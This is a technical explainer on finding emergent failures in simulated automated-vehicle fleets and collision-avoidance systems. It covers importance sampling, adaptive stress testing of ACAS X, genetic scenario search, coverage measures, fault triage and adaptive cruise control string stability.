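In *Concept-of-Operations for Testing AI Systems*, Sherry, Shortle and colleagues propose using a fast digital twin to find accidents in which no component fails. They include two statistical techniques that make rare events occur more often in the simulation while still letting testers estimate their real frequency.

In importance sampling, testers make rare conditions common in simulation and then correct for this in their calculations. The shuttle's developers could simulate heavy rain, a crowded square and a parked van in half of the runs each. All three would coincide in one run in eight, so 23 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the blockage. Because the combination occurs in 1 of 2,000 real cases, each run that combines all three counts as 0.004 of a run (0.0005 ÷ 0.125) when the developers calculate how often the blockage happens.

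Simulation splitting suits events that develop in stages. Suppose the two shuttles come face to face in 1 in 100 runs, and 1 in 20 of those encounters ends in a blockage. The developers start 1,000 runs, and about ten reach the encounter. They copy each of these runs 20 times from that point and continue the copies with different random numbers. About ten of the 200 copies end in a blockage. Ordinary random testing would need about 20,000 complete runs to produce as many blockages.

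Both techniques require the developers to suspect which conditions or stages lead to trouble. If they don't think the van matters, they won't make it more common. Sherry and colleagues also present only a concept; they plan demonstrations but report no results.

### Four sources of scenarios

Developers can get ideas for scenarios from four main sources.

| Source | Possible scenario for the shuttle | Strength | Weakness |
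|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | An operator approves a move while watching delayed video | Needs no accident history | Covers only the links the analysts drew |
| Accident and insurance records | A driver turns across the shuttle's path at a known black spot | Describes real events and places | Describes human drivers |
| Combinations of ODD attributes | Rain at dusk, with a full square and a van in the loading bay | Includes combinations that look harmless | Numbers grow quickly, and timing is easy to overlook |
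| Automated search | Two shuttles reach a narrow gap at speeds that make both keep changing their plans | Learns from earlier runs | Finds what its scoring rewards |

Moylan calls OmniCAV's approach hazard-based testing, which means looking for how a system fails instead of confirming how it works. The team applied STPA to the van's automated control system and derived 1,190 requirements and over 3,000 scenarios. For the van's electronically controlled brakes, the team derived 3,736 requirements and over 5,000 scenarios.

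The team wrote more scenarios for the brakes than for the control system, which does the driving, but it analysed the control system at a higher level of abstraction. The difference therefore probably reflects the detail of each analysis more than where the danger lies. The counts also don't measure how many problems the scenarios revealed.

Running 8,000 scenarios once each would take about a week on one computer at 80 seconds per run. But each scenario has parameters, such as the speed of an approaching car. Testing every combination of ten values for each of three parameters would take eight million runs, or 20 years. Moylan warns that even one scenario can have unlimited permutations. OmniCAV therefore aimed to automate the choice of parameters and find the worst combination for the vehicle.

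The team used two British accident databases, Stats19 and RAIDS, to find accident hotspots and contributing factors. It also identified common situations from anonymised claims provided by the insurer Admiral, a project partner. Claims may include minor collisions, which official figures often miss. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes in the United States may go unreported.

These records mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A shuttle will not drive drunk, but a drunk driver may still hit it, so the records are a good source of dangerous places and of things other people do. Few automated vehicles were on the road when the accidents happened, so the records contain little about how such vehicles affect one another, for example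 when ten shuttles all reconnect to a server at the same moment.

Combining ODD attributes gives a more systematic set of scenarios, but testing every combination is impossible. HORIBA MIRA's example of 20 parameters with ten values each has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. Software testers often cover every pair of values instead, which in this example takes at least 100 runs, and in practice somewhat more. Covering every group of three values takes at least 1,000. A pairwise set would include rain with a crowded square, and a crowded square with a van, but might not include all three together.

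Timing is harder to cover. Sherry and colleagues describe an accident at Munich Airport in which a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 ran off the runway although no component had failed. The airport had moved the antenna of a landing beam to accommodate larger aircraft. In poor visibility, a controller tried to shorten the queue by letting another aircraft take off from partway along the runway. The 777's crew had decided to practise an automatic landing. The departing aircraft deflected the beam, and the 777 followed the deflected beam. After touchdown, the automation prevented the crew from selecting a go-around.

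A tester could combine poor visibility, a mid-runway take-off and an automatic landing in one scenario and still see a normal landing, because the departing aircraft also had to disturb the beam at the wrong moment for the landing to go wrong. An automated search can keep adjusting the timing of that disturbance after each run.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of automated search because each aircraft's manoeuvres change the situation for the others. When two aircraft come too close, the avoidance system on each one issues an instruction to the pilot to climb or descend.

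In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

It is easy to make a simulated encounter end badly if a pilot may do something absurd at the last second. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. At each time step *t*, the simulator is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>* and some random disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>* occurs. In this study, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, apart from those the avoidance system had ordered. The search tries to

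maximise *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>0</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …

provided that the run ends in a failure. Each *p* is the likelihood of a disturbance in the state where it occurs.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood as a reward, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. At the end it receives a fixed reward if a near collision occurred, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if none did. Because the penalty is smaller for a narrow miss than for a wide one, the program can make progress before it has found any failure.

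In the shuttle example, the search might find two ways to cause a collision with a cyclist. In one, the cyclist drifts towards the shuttle in three small movements, each with a probability of 0.1, for a combined probability of 0.001. In the other, the cyclist swerves violently, with a probability of one in a million. The search would rank the three small movements higher, and they are probably more useful to an engineer.

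The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator was complicated, with separate models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. The search therefore controlled only the seeds, the numbers that determine a random number generator's output. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

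The program arranged the seeds in a tree, in which each branch is a different continuation of the encounter. It tried a branch, completed the run with random seeds and recorded the total reward. To choose among the branches it had already tried at a given point, it picked the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *Q* is the branch's average reward so far, *N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the branch, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours branches with high average rewards, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried, so that the program does not settle too early on one kind of failure.

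Lee and colleagues' search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The team started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to conflict, and the search then selected unfavourable manoeuvres, so these figures are not accident rates. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time as the search.

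One of the three-aircraft failures is an example of emergent behaviour. Avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two, in which case it normally stays level while they pass above and below. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages, followed the same vertical instruction and continued to converge without gaining any vertical separation. Each pairwise exchange followed the rules, and the problem appeared only when a third aircraft was involved.

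The result shows that an automated search can find a real design weakness without guidance on where to look, but the ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this one. The team found it in simulation, using a prototype, and reported its results to the developers. OmniCAV's published accounts contain nothing comparable.

The two-aircraft failures often involved delay. In one, an aircraft received an instruction to climb while it was above the other. The pilot was modelled as taking five seconds to respond, and by then the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the first climbed towards the one it was trying to avoid. A similar delay could lead a remote operator to approve a shuttle's move after the gap in traffic has closed.

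Lee and colleagues also used the search to compare ACAS X with TCAS. They ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded near collisions that occurred with one system but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions in each direction, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. The shuttle's developers could compare new software with the previous version in the same way. This would reveal dangerous behaviour that an update introduced, even if it made the shuttle safer overall.

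Researchers still relied on random encounters to measure overall safety. Lee and colleagues cite a set of 75 million encounters in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision from 4.36 to 3.63 per 10,000 encounters. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) similarly describes using random simulation to estimate failure probabilities and stress testing to study difficult cases. It also reports that researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to automated driving.

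The method depends heavily on the model of disturbances. Some of the failures that Lee and colleagues found required pilots to manoeuvre more aggressively than they normally do. The simulator left out the early warnings that would have made such mistakes less likely, and it assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed. If the shuttle's twin gives a cyclist's sudden swerve the wrong probability, the search may focus on unrealistic collisions or discount realistic ones as too unlikely.

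### Searching for encounters between automated vehicles

Huai and colleagues developed DoppelTest, which searches for problems among several vehicles that all run the driving software under test. Cavaleri and colleagues compare DoppelTest with their own method, EVITA. Both methods use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random scenarios, scores them, keeps the best, and creates new ones by mixing and altering those it kept.

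DoppelTest scores scenarios mainly by the violations vehicles commit, such as colliding or running a red light. Cavaleri and colleagues argue that this leads the search to find the same problem repeatedly, since a scenario that reliably causes one kind of collision keeps earning a high score. EVITA instead rewards scenarios in which vehicles affect one another often and in different ways. It does not count collisions in its scores, on the theory that varied interactions will produce varied collisions.

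To count interactions, EVITA first has to detect when a vehicle changes its plan. Cavaleri and colleagues tested it with two driving systems. Apollo, an industrial system from the Chinese company Baidu, sends a message when it replans and gives the reason. FrenetiX, a research planner, makes a new plan at every control cycle even if nothing has changed. For FrenetiX, EVITA compares each plan with the previous one and adds up the distances between the positions they give for the same moments:

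*D* = Σ |old planned position − new planned position|

If two plans cover the same 20 moments and differ by 5 centimetres at each, *D* is 1 metre. EVITA records a change of plan only if *D* exceeds a threshold. It then looks for a likely cause nearby, such as another vehicle, and ignores routine changes such as moving into the lane for the next exit.

EVITA next classifies each interaction by its effect. It takes the last moment that both plans cover and measures how far the planned position has moved forwards or backwards and left or right. If a vehicle decides to brake for another, its new planned position will be behind the old one. EVITA marks the result on a grid that spans two lane widths across the road and two car lengths along it. Cells far from the centre of this interaction map represent large changes of plan. The number of filled cells shows how many types of interaction the tests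 have produced.

The genetic search then looks for better scenarios. It keeps the road fixed and varies the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of any traffic lights. Each scenario receives three scores:

- the total number of interactions, which should be high;
- the difference between its mix of interactions and the most similar mix in any earlier scenario, which should also be high;
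- the number of vehicles, which should be low.

EVITA compares scenarios on each of these scores separately. Suppose two scenarios are equally novel, but one produces 40 interactions with three vehicles and the other produces 35 with five. The first ranks higher because it produces more interactions with fewer vehicles. A scenario with 60 interactions and six vehicles ranks neither above nor below the first, because it produces more interactions but uses more vehicles, so the search can keep both.

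To create a new scenario, EVITA may take some vehicles from one scenario and the rest from another. It may also move a vehicle by up to 50 metres, change its lane, or add or remove a vehicle. It discards impossible scenarios, such as those in which two vehicles start in the same place.

This scoring works well for detecting mutual adjustment. If two FrenetiX vehicles keep changing their plans in response to each other for two seconds, EVITA can count an interaction for each vehicle every tenth of a second. A scripted car that drives past would score much less.

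Cavaleri and colleagues ran Apollo on a model of a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs. EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, while DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types. The researchers defined a type by the part of the vehicle hit, the relative speed and the angle, which allows 968 possible types. EVITA also found more speeding and traffic-light violations. With FrenetiX, it found more distinct types of collision than DoppelTest on all five suburban and highway maps.

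EVITA's penalty on extra vehicles makes failures easier to understand, since an engineer can more easily work out why three vehicles collided than why eight did, but it is a serious limitation for testing a fleet. The FrenetiX tests had at most eight vehicles and lasted no more than 20 seconds of simulated time, while the Apollo tests had at most five. Ten shuttles waiting for one remote operator would not fit in such a test, and the search would favour removing some of them. A traffic wave may also need a longer line of vehicles and several minutes to develop. The shuttle's developers would have to remove the penalty and reward different outcomes, such as the longest wait for an operator.

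It is also unclear how many of the collisions were emergent, because Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with another method that uses several automated vehicles, not with tests of one automated vehicle among scripted cars. Some of the 53 collisions might have happened in those simpler tests too. In each test, all the vehicles under test ran the same driving software, and nobody repeated the collisions with real vehicles. EVITA also leaves out pedestrians, which DoppelTest includes.

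### Search guided by a language model

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called CREAD. The "agents" in the title are parts of the testing software, not vehicles. One uses a large language model to create driving scenarios with disturbances such as fog or darkness. Another compares the vehicle's behaviour with and without the disturbance. An orchestrator uses the results to decide which scenarios to develop further.

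Gu and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose agents did not share results and with the scenario-writing agent alone. They ran 50 iterations of each in two environments.

| Failures per 100 scenarios | Full system | Agents not sharing results | Scenario writer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 52 | 58 | 38 |

Sharing results helped greatly on the highway but not on the roundabout, where the vehicles interacted more. If each iteration tested one scenario, the roundabout figures amount to 26 failures against 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full system found more failures but not many more kinds of failure. On both roads, all three versions averaged between 3.7 and 3.9 of the five predefined types.

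These results provide little evidence about emergent behaviour among automated vehicles, because Gu and colleagues used a simple simulator and one vehicle with hand-written driving rules. They had no simulated cameras or lidar, so they represented fog and darkness by adding errors to the vehicle's information about its surroundings. They were mainly interested in how such errors affect the vehicle's later decisions. The shuttle's developers could still use the language model to suggest unusual situations, which a method such as EVITA could then adjust.

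### When to stop

For random runs, the developers can set a stopping point in advance. If they want 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 2,000 runs, they can stop after about 6,000 runs without seeing it. If they see it and fix the software, they have to restart the count. The result applies only to the mix of situations from which they drew the runs.

Another rule, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the probability that the next in a series of random runs will show a new kind of behaviour. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If the developers have seen three kinds of blockage exactly once each in 6,000 runs, the probability is about 1 in 2,000. They can then decide whether finding perhaps one more kind is worth another 2,000 runs.

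Neither rule works for an automated search, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones. When it finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty for the encounters in which they found no near collision. In practice, teams stop when they run out of time or when several searches from different starting points find nothing new.

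The developers can check the search with a positive control, as they did the twin. They could change the shuttles' rules so that two shuttles block each other in one unusual situation, without telling the people who run the search. The planted problem should resemble the behaviour they are worried about, since a search that can find a two-vehicle collision may miss a queue of ten vehicles.

Sherry and colleagues propose keeping the twin running after the system enters service, focusing on unusual cases and the events that precede accidents. This makes sense for the shuttle because its software, its route and the habits of people around it will change.

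### What coverage measures show

Coverage is the share of some list or space that the tests have reached. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, describes coverage as a way to choose tests and decide when to stop testing. Requirements coverage measures how many of the system's requirements the tests have checked. Situation coverage measures how many arrangements of the road and its users they have included. Behaviour coverage measures how much of the range of possible actions and reactions has appeared in the tests.

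Coverage measures are good at exposing gaps, such as when the shuttle has never been tested with a cyclist in the rain. But high coverage does not mean that the shuttle behaved safely, or even that the tests were difficult. A run in which a cyclist passes at a comfortable distance can fill the same entry as one in which the shuttle nearly hits the cyclist.

Franco-Vivo's experiment shows that situation coverage can fall even as tests become more effective. Up to five simulated pedestrians stood beside a straight road while an automated vehicle approached. Some acted at random, while others used more sophisticated strategies, such as waiting for the vehicle to come close before crossing. Franco-Vivo counted a test as interesting if a pedestrian entered the vehicle's path early enough for the vehicle to avoid a collision, and ended the test at that point. With few pedestrians, the more sophisticated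 ones produced interesting tests sooner. Their tests therefore ended earlier and covered fewer situations, so a team that judged its tests by situation coverage alone would have preferred the random pedestrians.

In the Apollo tests on the Sunnyvale street, covering more types of interaction was evidently not enough to find more types of collision. DoppelTest covered slightly more types of interaction than EVITA but found only 4 distinct types of collision, against EVITA's 14. This does not fit neatly with Cavaleri and colleagues' conclusion that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions.

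Coverage also depends on what the developers included in the list, so even a twin without cyclists could reach 100%. A coverage figure is therefore useful only alongside the list and the developers' record of what they left out of the twin.

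## Telling emergent behaviour from faults and simulation errors

Suppose an overnight search finds a run in which two shuttles stop face to face beside the loading bay for three minutes. Nothing collides, and neither shuttle reports an error. The cause could be a faulty component, an error in the simulation, or emergent behaviour between two shuttles that both worked as designed. The developers need to find out which it is before they change anything.

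Unexpected behaviour can have more than one explanation, so finding a fault doesn't end the investigation. Rushby's slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, from the research institute SRI International, describe engineers who verify that components A and B work together, and then that A and C do. When all three run together, something C does, such as failing in an untidy way, disrupts the exchange between A and B, even though both are behaving correctly.

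### From a surprising run to its cause

The developers start by repeating the run with the same random seeds, software versions and settings. If the shuttles don't stop this time, something outside the recorded inputs made the difference, such as the order in which the computer processed two messages. This often suggests a simulator problem, but real systems can behave this way too. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, describe a seat-reservation system in which one type of program locks the payment record and then the seat record, and another type locks them in the opposite order. Programs of the same type can run together indefinitely without trouble. When the types mix, one program may hold the payment record while another holds the seat record, and each waits permanently for the other. Whether this happens depends on tiny differences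 in timing. The developers should therefore repeat the run perhaps 100 times and record how often the shuttles stop, rather than discard the result because it failed to recur once.

They can also check for faults at this stage by comparing each component's log with its specification. If a camera dropped out for a second, they rerun the scenario without the dropout. If the stoppage disappears, they restore the dropout but leave only one shuttle on the street. If that shuttle also stops for three minutes, it has an ordinary fault. If the stoppage happens only with both the dropout and the second shuttle, they need to repair the fault and investigate the interaction.

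Next, the developers remove actors until the behaviour vanishes. If the run contained 32 other road users and only one of them matters, they can find it in five runs by deleting half of the candidates each time. The search takes longer if several matter, because deleting half may remove only some of them. Cavaleri and colleagues avoid some of this work by making EVITA favour scenarios with few vehicles. Removing a cyclist can also prevent a stoppage just because one shuttle then arrives two seconds earlier, so the developers should try each reduced scenario with several seeds and starting times.

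Once only the two shuttles and a parked van remain, the developers replace one shuttle with a scripted copy. The script should come from a run in which that shuttle had the street to itself, because a script from the blocked run would stop it in the same place again. If the other shuttle waits for the scripted one to pass and then drives on, the blockage depended on the replaced shuttle's reactions. The developers then swap the roles. If the street clears both times, the blockage required both shuttles to react to each other.

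The fourth step is to change the simulator or its time step. *Asynchronous Networks* (2017), a mathematical paper, gives an example of why the time step matters. At a junction with four stop signs, total deadlock occurs if four cars arrive at the same time. Exact ties should almost never happen, but drivers can judge arrival times only approximately, so ties do occur in practice.

A simulator can create false ties by treating arrivals in the same time step as simultaneous. Suppose two shuttles each reach a junction at a random moment in the same ten-second period. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, they arrive in the same step 1% of the time. With a step of 0.01 seconds, this falls to 0.1%. If the number of stoppages also falls tenfold, the time step is producing them. However, the real street may still be unsafe. If real shuttles can't tell which came first when they arrive within 0.3 seconds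 of each other, about 6% of these meetings will be ties. The twin needs to model that uncertainty, because a smaller time step alone would hide the problem.

Running the scenario in a second simulator can expose other artefacts, as long as the two simulators don't share the suspect part. Putting real components in the loop also helps, which Moylan says is why OmniCAV used as much of the van's real software and hardware as possible.

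Finally, the developers trace the cause. If two runs are almost identical but only one ends in a blockage, they can compare the logs to find the first difference and follow its effects. They may find that the first shuttle slowed, the second treated this as a signal to go, and the first detected the movement and stopped. They then test this explanation by preventing one of the steps, for instance by making the second shuttle ignore small changes in the first one's speed. If the blockage still occurs, the explanation is wrong.

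Telling emergent behaviour from faults and simulation errors requires logs with precise timestamps. Kopetz and colleagues point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Investigators could not reconstruct the cause, partly because nobody had a detailed record of the order of events.

A log of messages is also incomplete, because vehicles influence one another through their movements. Kopetz and colleagues call this a "stigmergic" flow of information, in which one system changes the shared surroundings and another observes the change. The shuttles may exchange no messages at the loading bay, so the log for each shuttle has to include what that shuttle perceived, what it expected the other to do and why it changed its plan. The log also needs enough detail, because one that records speeds once a second may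 miss a brake application lasting 0.4 seconds.

### Counting failures that need two conditions

The procedure above explains a single run. To find out whether two conditions regularly cause trouble together, the developers can count failures over many runs, where a failure means the street stays blocked for more than a minute. They run the scenario 1,000 times for each combination of two conditions. All the figures are invented.

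| | No van in the loading bay | Van in the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car with a human driver | 2 failures | 5 failures |
| Oncoming shuttle | 4 failures | 61 failures |

On its own, the van adds three failures (5 − 2), and the oncoming shuttle adds two (4 − 2). If their effects simply added up, there would be seven failures with both present (2 + 3 + 2). The actual number is 61, and the difference is the interaction:

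61 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 54 failures per 1,000 runs

Each count varies by chance, with a variance of roughly the count multiplied by the fraction of runs that did not fail. For 61 failures, that is 61 × 0.939, or about 57. The variances of the four counts add up to about 68, so the standard error of the interaction is √68, or about 8.3. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 16. The interaction is therefore 54 ± 16, which is well above zero.

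A team that tested the van and the second shuttle separately would have seen failure rates of 0.5% or less and might have approved both, even though the system fails when both are present.

The calculation assumes that separate effects add, but they might multiply instead. The van multiplies the failures by 2.5 and the oncoming shuttle doubles them, so if the effects multiply, the two together should produce ten failures. The choice makes little difference here because 61 is far more than either seven or ten. It would matter if the last cell had 12 failures, which is close to ten but well above seven.

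A large interaction also doesn't prove the behaviour is real. A bug in the twin that appears only when two shuttles are beside a parked van would produce the same table. The developers should repeat the 1,000 runs for the last cell with a smaller time step, and perhaps in another simulator, before trusting the result.

Rushby's example involves three components, so testing every pair may not reveal it. Testing all eight combinations of three conditions would take 8,000 runs, or about a week on one computer. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, so the calculation is practical only for the few conditions that the developers already suspect after removing and replacing actors.

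### Mogul's kinds of misbehaviour

Some emergent behaviour has a recognisable pattern. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul called for a catalogue of such patterns and their usual causes. His examples came mostly from computer networks and operating systems, but six of the patterns he described apply readily to the shuttles. The table below lists what the developers could look for in each case and which simulation artefacts might produce the same pattern.

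| Kind | What the logs show | Example with shuttles | Possible artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | A quantity keeps rising and falling | Speeds surge and drop along a line of shuttles | Extra delay between linked simulators |
| Deadlock | Each vehicle waits for another, and nothing changes | Two shuttles block each other at the loading bay | Ties caused by a coarse time step |
| Livelock | Plans keep changing, but nobody makes progress | Two shuttles both start, both stop and both start again | Both vehicles use the same random numbers |
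| Unwanted synchronisation | Events that should be spread out occur together | Ten shuttles reconnect at the same moment | Every timer starts at zero when the run begins |
| Phase change | A small increase in load causes a large change | Nine shuttles run freely, and a tenth jams the street | The simulator reaches a limit on its own capacity |
| Thrashing | Repeated or competing work crowds out useful work | Repeated requests for help overload the control room's link | The simulator fails to clear old messages |

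Deadlock and livelock look similar if the developers record only positions, because the shuttles go nowhere in either case. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes them by activity: deadlocked robots can't act, while robots in a livelock keep reacting to one another without making progress. It uses "oscillation" for a recurring pattern, which can include attempts to resolve a deadlock. For example, a controller might free one robot by making another wait, which creates a new deadlock that leads back to the first. The shuttles' logs should therefore show each change of plan. A random pause before moving might end a livelock, but it won't help two shuttles that each need the other to reverse.

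Synchronisation is easier to measure. Suppose ten shuttles lose their connection and should each reconnect at a random moment in the next five seconds. If those five seconds are divided into ten equal slots, the probability that all ten shuttles reconnect in the same slot is one in a billion. Seeing this even once is strong evidence that something is coordinating them. The next step is to check whether the cause is the shuttles' software or the way the simulator starts their timers.

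Thrashing often starts with a sensible safeguard. Kopetz and colleagues describe an industrial plant in which a single serious fault sets off many alarms. The messages arrive late because the network is busy, so the alarm system sends them again. This makes the network busier still, and it may collapse even though each part of the system is following its instructions.

These failures may just be bugs. In *11/3 Reviews*, a set of university course comments on Mogul's paper, Gomez (2009) objects that software has an architect who sees the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from building a buggy system. Rushby suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance" in this context and attributes the failures to ignorance of requirements, components or interactions. He suggests that a property stops being emergent once someone can explain it.

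Kopetz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining emergence without reference to what anyone knows. They call a behaviour emergent if it differs in kind from anything the parts do in isolation. A deadlock remains emergent even though computer scientists explained it around 1970. Their definition is more useful for keeping test records, because the classification doesn't change when an engineer solves the problem. It also helps developers decide where to look for a remedy. If they call the blocked shuttles a bug, someone will search each shuttle's software for an error and may find none.

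A behaviour that matches a pattern in the table may still be an artefact, since the last column lists one for every kind. *An exploration-based taxonomy for emergent behavior analysis in simulations* (2007) uses categories to choose suitable ways to explore an unexplained behaviour. Only an explanation can then show whether the behaviour is valid or comes from a design or coding error. For the shuttles, engineers would explore a suspected deadlock by recording which vehicle is waiting for which, and a suspected phase change by running the simulation with eight, nine, ten and eleven vehicles.

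### How a line of cars amplifies a disturbance

Oscillation can build up so gradually that a test of one vehicle misses it. The earlier traffic example used cars that respond only to the speed of the car in front. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen distance behind another, responds to the gap as well. A simple version sets the car's acceleration to

*k*<sub>1</sub>(gap − standstill gap − *τ* × speed) + *k*<sub>2</sub>(speed of the car in front − own speed)

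The standstill gap is the distance the car leaves when it has stopped. In this model, *τ* is the time gap the driver has chosen, not a delay. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> determines how strongly the car corrects its distance, and *k*<sub>2</sub> how strongly it matches the speed of the car in front.

Let *u* be the speed of the car in front and *v* the speed of the follower. The gap grows at the rate *u* − *v*. Differentiating the rule and collecting terms gives

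*v*″ + (*k*<sub>1</sub>*τ* + *k*<sub>2</sub>)*v*′ + *k*<sub>1</sub>*v* = *k*<sub>2</sub>*u*′ + *k*<sub>1</sub>*u*

where one dash means the rate of change and two dashes mean the rate of change of that rate. Now suppose that the speed of the car in front rises and falls smoothly, with an angular frequency *ω*. The follower's speed will settle into the same rhythm. If *R* is the size of its swing divided by the size of the swing in front, then

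*R*² = (*k*<sub>1</sub>² + *k*<sub>2</sub>²*ω*²) ÷ [(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *ω*²)² + (*k*<sub>1</sub>*τ* + *k*<sub>2</sub>)²*ω*²]

The disturbance doesn't grow if *R* is at most 1, which means that the denominator must be at least as large as the numerator. After expanding both and cancelling, this becomes

*ω*² + *k*<sub>1</sub>(*k*<sub>1</sub>*τ*² + 2*k*<sub>2</sub>*τ* − 2) ≥ 0

For a very slow disturbance, *ω*² is close to zero and can't compensate for a negative second term. No disturbance of any frequency will grow, therefore, if

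*k*<sub>1</sub>*τ*² + 2*k*<sub>2</sub>*τ* ≥ 2

Engineers call a line of vehicles with this property string stable.

With *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, *k*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 and *τ* = 1.5 seconds, the sum is 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, which is too small. Each follower amplifies the worst disturbance, which repeats about every 32 seconds, by about 8%. If the lead car's speed varies at that rate by 2 mph either side of 30 mph, the first follower's varies by about 2.2 mph. A car tested alone would easily pass, but the amplification compounds from car to car. The tenth follower's swing is about 2.1 times the lead car's (1.078<sup>10</sup>), and the twentieth's is about 4.5 times, or 9 mph either side.

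Raising *k*<sub>2</sub> to 0.6 makes the sum 0.225 + 1.8 = 2.025, which fixes the problem. Lengthening the time gap to about 2.4 seconds without changing *k*<sub>2</sub> would also fix it, but the cars would take up more of the road.

The developers have to adapt the triage steps to this case. If they remove cars from the line one at a time, the swing at the back shrinks gradually, and no single removal makes it disappear. Scripting the lead car changes nothing, because it wasn't reacting to the others. The disturbance travels only backwards, and the cars do not adjust to one another as the two shuttles did. Kopetz and colleagues would call this a cascade, in which a change in one part causes successive changes in many others. Scripting a car in the middle of the line to hold a steady speed would stop the disturbance there.

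The run must also be long enough and contain the right disturbance. With the original settings, disturbances that repeat more often than every 21 seconds shrink as they travel and slower ones grow, so a 20-second run could not contain one full cycle of a growing disturbance.

### Cruise control on the road

Measurements of a commercial car show the same effect. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues drove a 2015 luxury electric car behind another vehicle and recorded its speed and spacing. They fitted the same kind of model as above separately to the data for the car's shortest and longest following settings. The best-fitting model was string unstable in both cases, so even the longest setting did not leave a large enough gap to prevent the instability. They also found that a moderately long line of these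 cars would still damp some disturbances, as expected from the calculation.

Gunter's group then tested seven commercial systems and reported in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) that the fitted models of all seven were string unstable. They checked this for one car model with a line of identical cars on the road. A speed change of 6 mph at the front grew to 25 mph further back, and the last car's cruise control disengaged.

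This is persuasive evidence for the method. The researchers measured how one car follows another, calculated what a line of such cars would do, and then saw real cars do it. A manufacturer could make a similar calculation from a planned controller alone, before building a car. But these cars were already on sale, so the experiments do not show that anyone found the problem early in development.

The calculation also assumes that the car accelerates exactly as the rule requests. *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) examines the software that turns the request into throttle and brake commands. If this software is slow, a line of cars can amplify disturbances even when the rule itself is sound. The improved settings above still work if the car responds half a second late, but with a delay of one second, each follower can amplify a disturbance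 by more than a third. This is far more than the original 8%, and it affects quicker disturbances than before. A team that tested these settings only in a behavioural model could therefore put a worse controller on the road.

### Behaviour that breaks no rule

After a run, software usually checks the behaviour against a list of safety rules, which testers call oracles. Typical rules forbid collisions, running red lights and driving too close. The line of cars may not break any of these rules for a long time, and the two blocked shuttles never do.

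Rushby explains that engineers can prove a design has every property they listed, yet the system can still fail because of a property nobody thought to list. He suggests that the missing property may belong to the whole system and make no sense for any part. For example, a collision can't be described in terms of a brake controller alone, or a queue in terms of a single car. He notes that most of Mogul's examples involve worse performance or unfairness rather than outright failure.

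One remedy is to measure the whole street as well as the individual vehicles. The shuttle's developers could record the average journey time, the longest wait for a remote operator, the number of stationary vehicles, and how often vehicles change their plans. For safety-critical systems, Kopetz and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that checks the overall state for departures from what the designers intended. It can be much simpler than the individual systems because it doesn't need information about how they make decisions. In the twin, such a monitor could mark unusual runs for inspection.

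Detecting unusual behaviour requires a criterion for what counts as unusual, which is hard to set in advance. For example, nobody can say in advance exactly how long a shuttle should take to cross a busy square on a wet afternoon.

### Comparing paired runs

*Metamorphic testing* lets testers check a system without knowing the exact result to expect. They run a scenario, change it in a way whose effect they can predict, run it again and compare the two results. For example, they can expect the crossing to take no longer when there are fewer people in the square, even if they don't know how long it should take.

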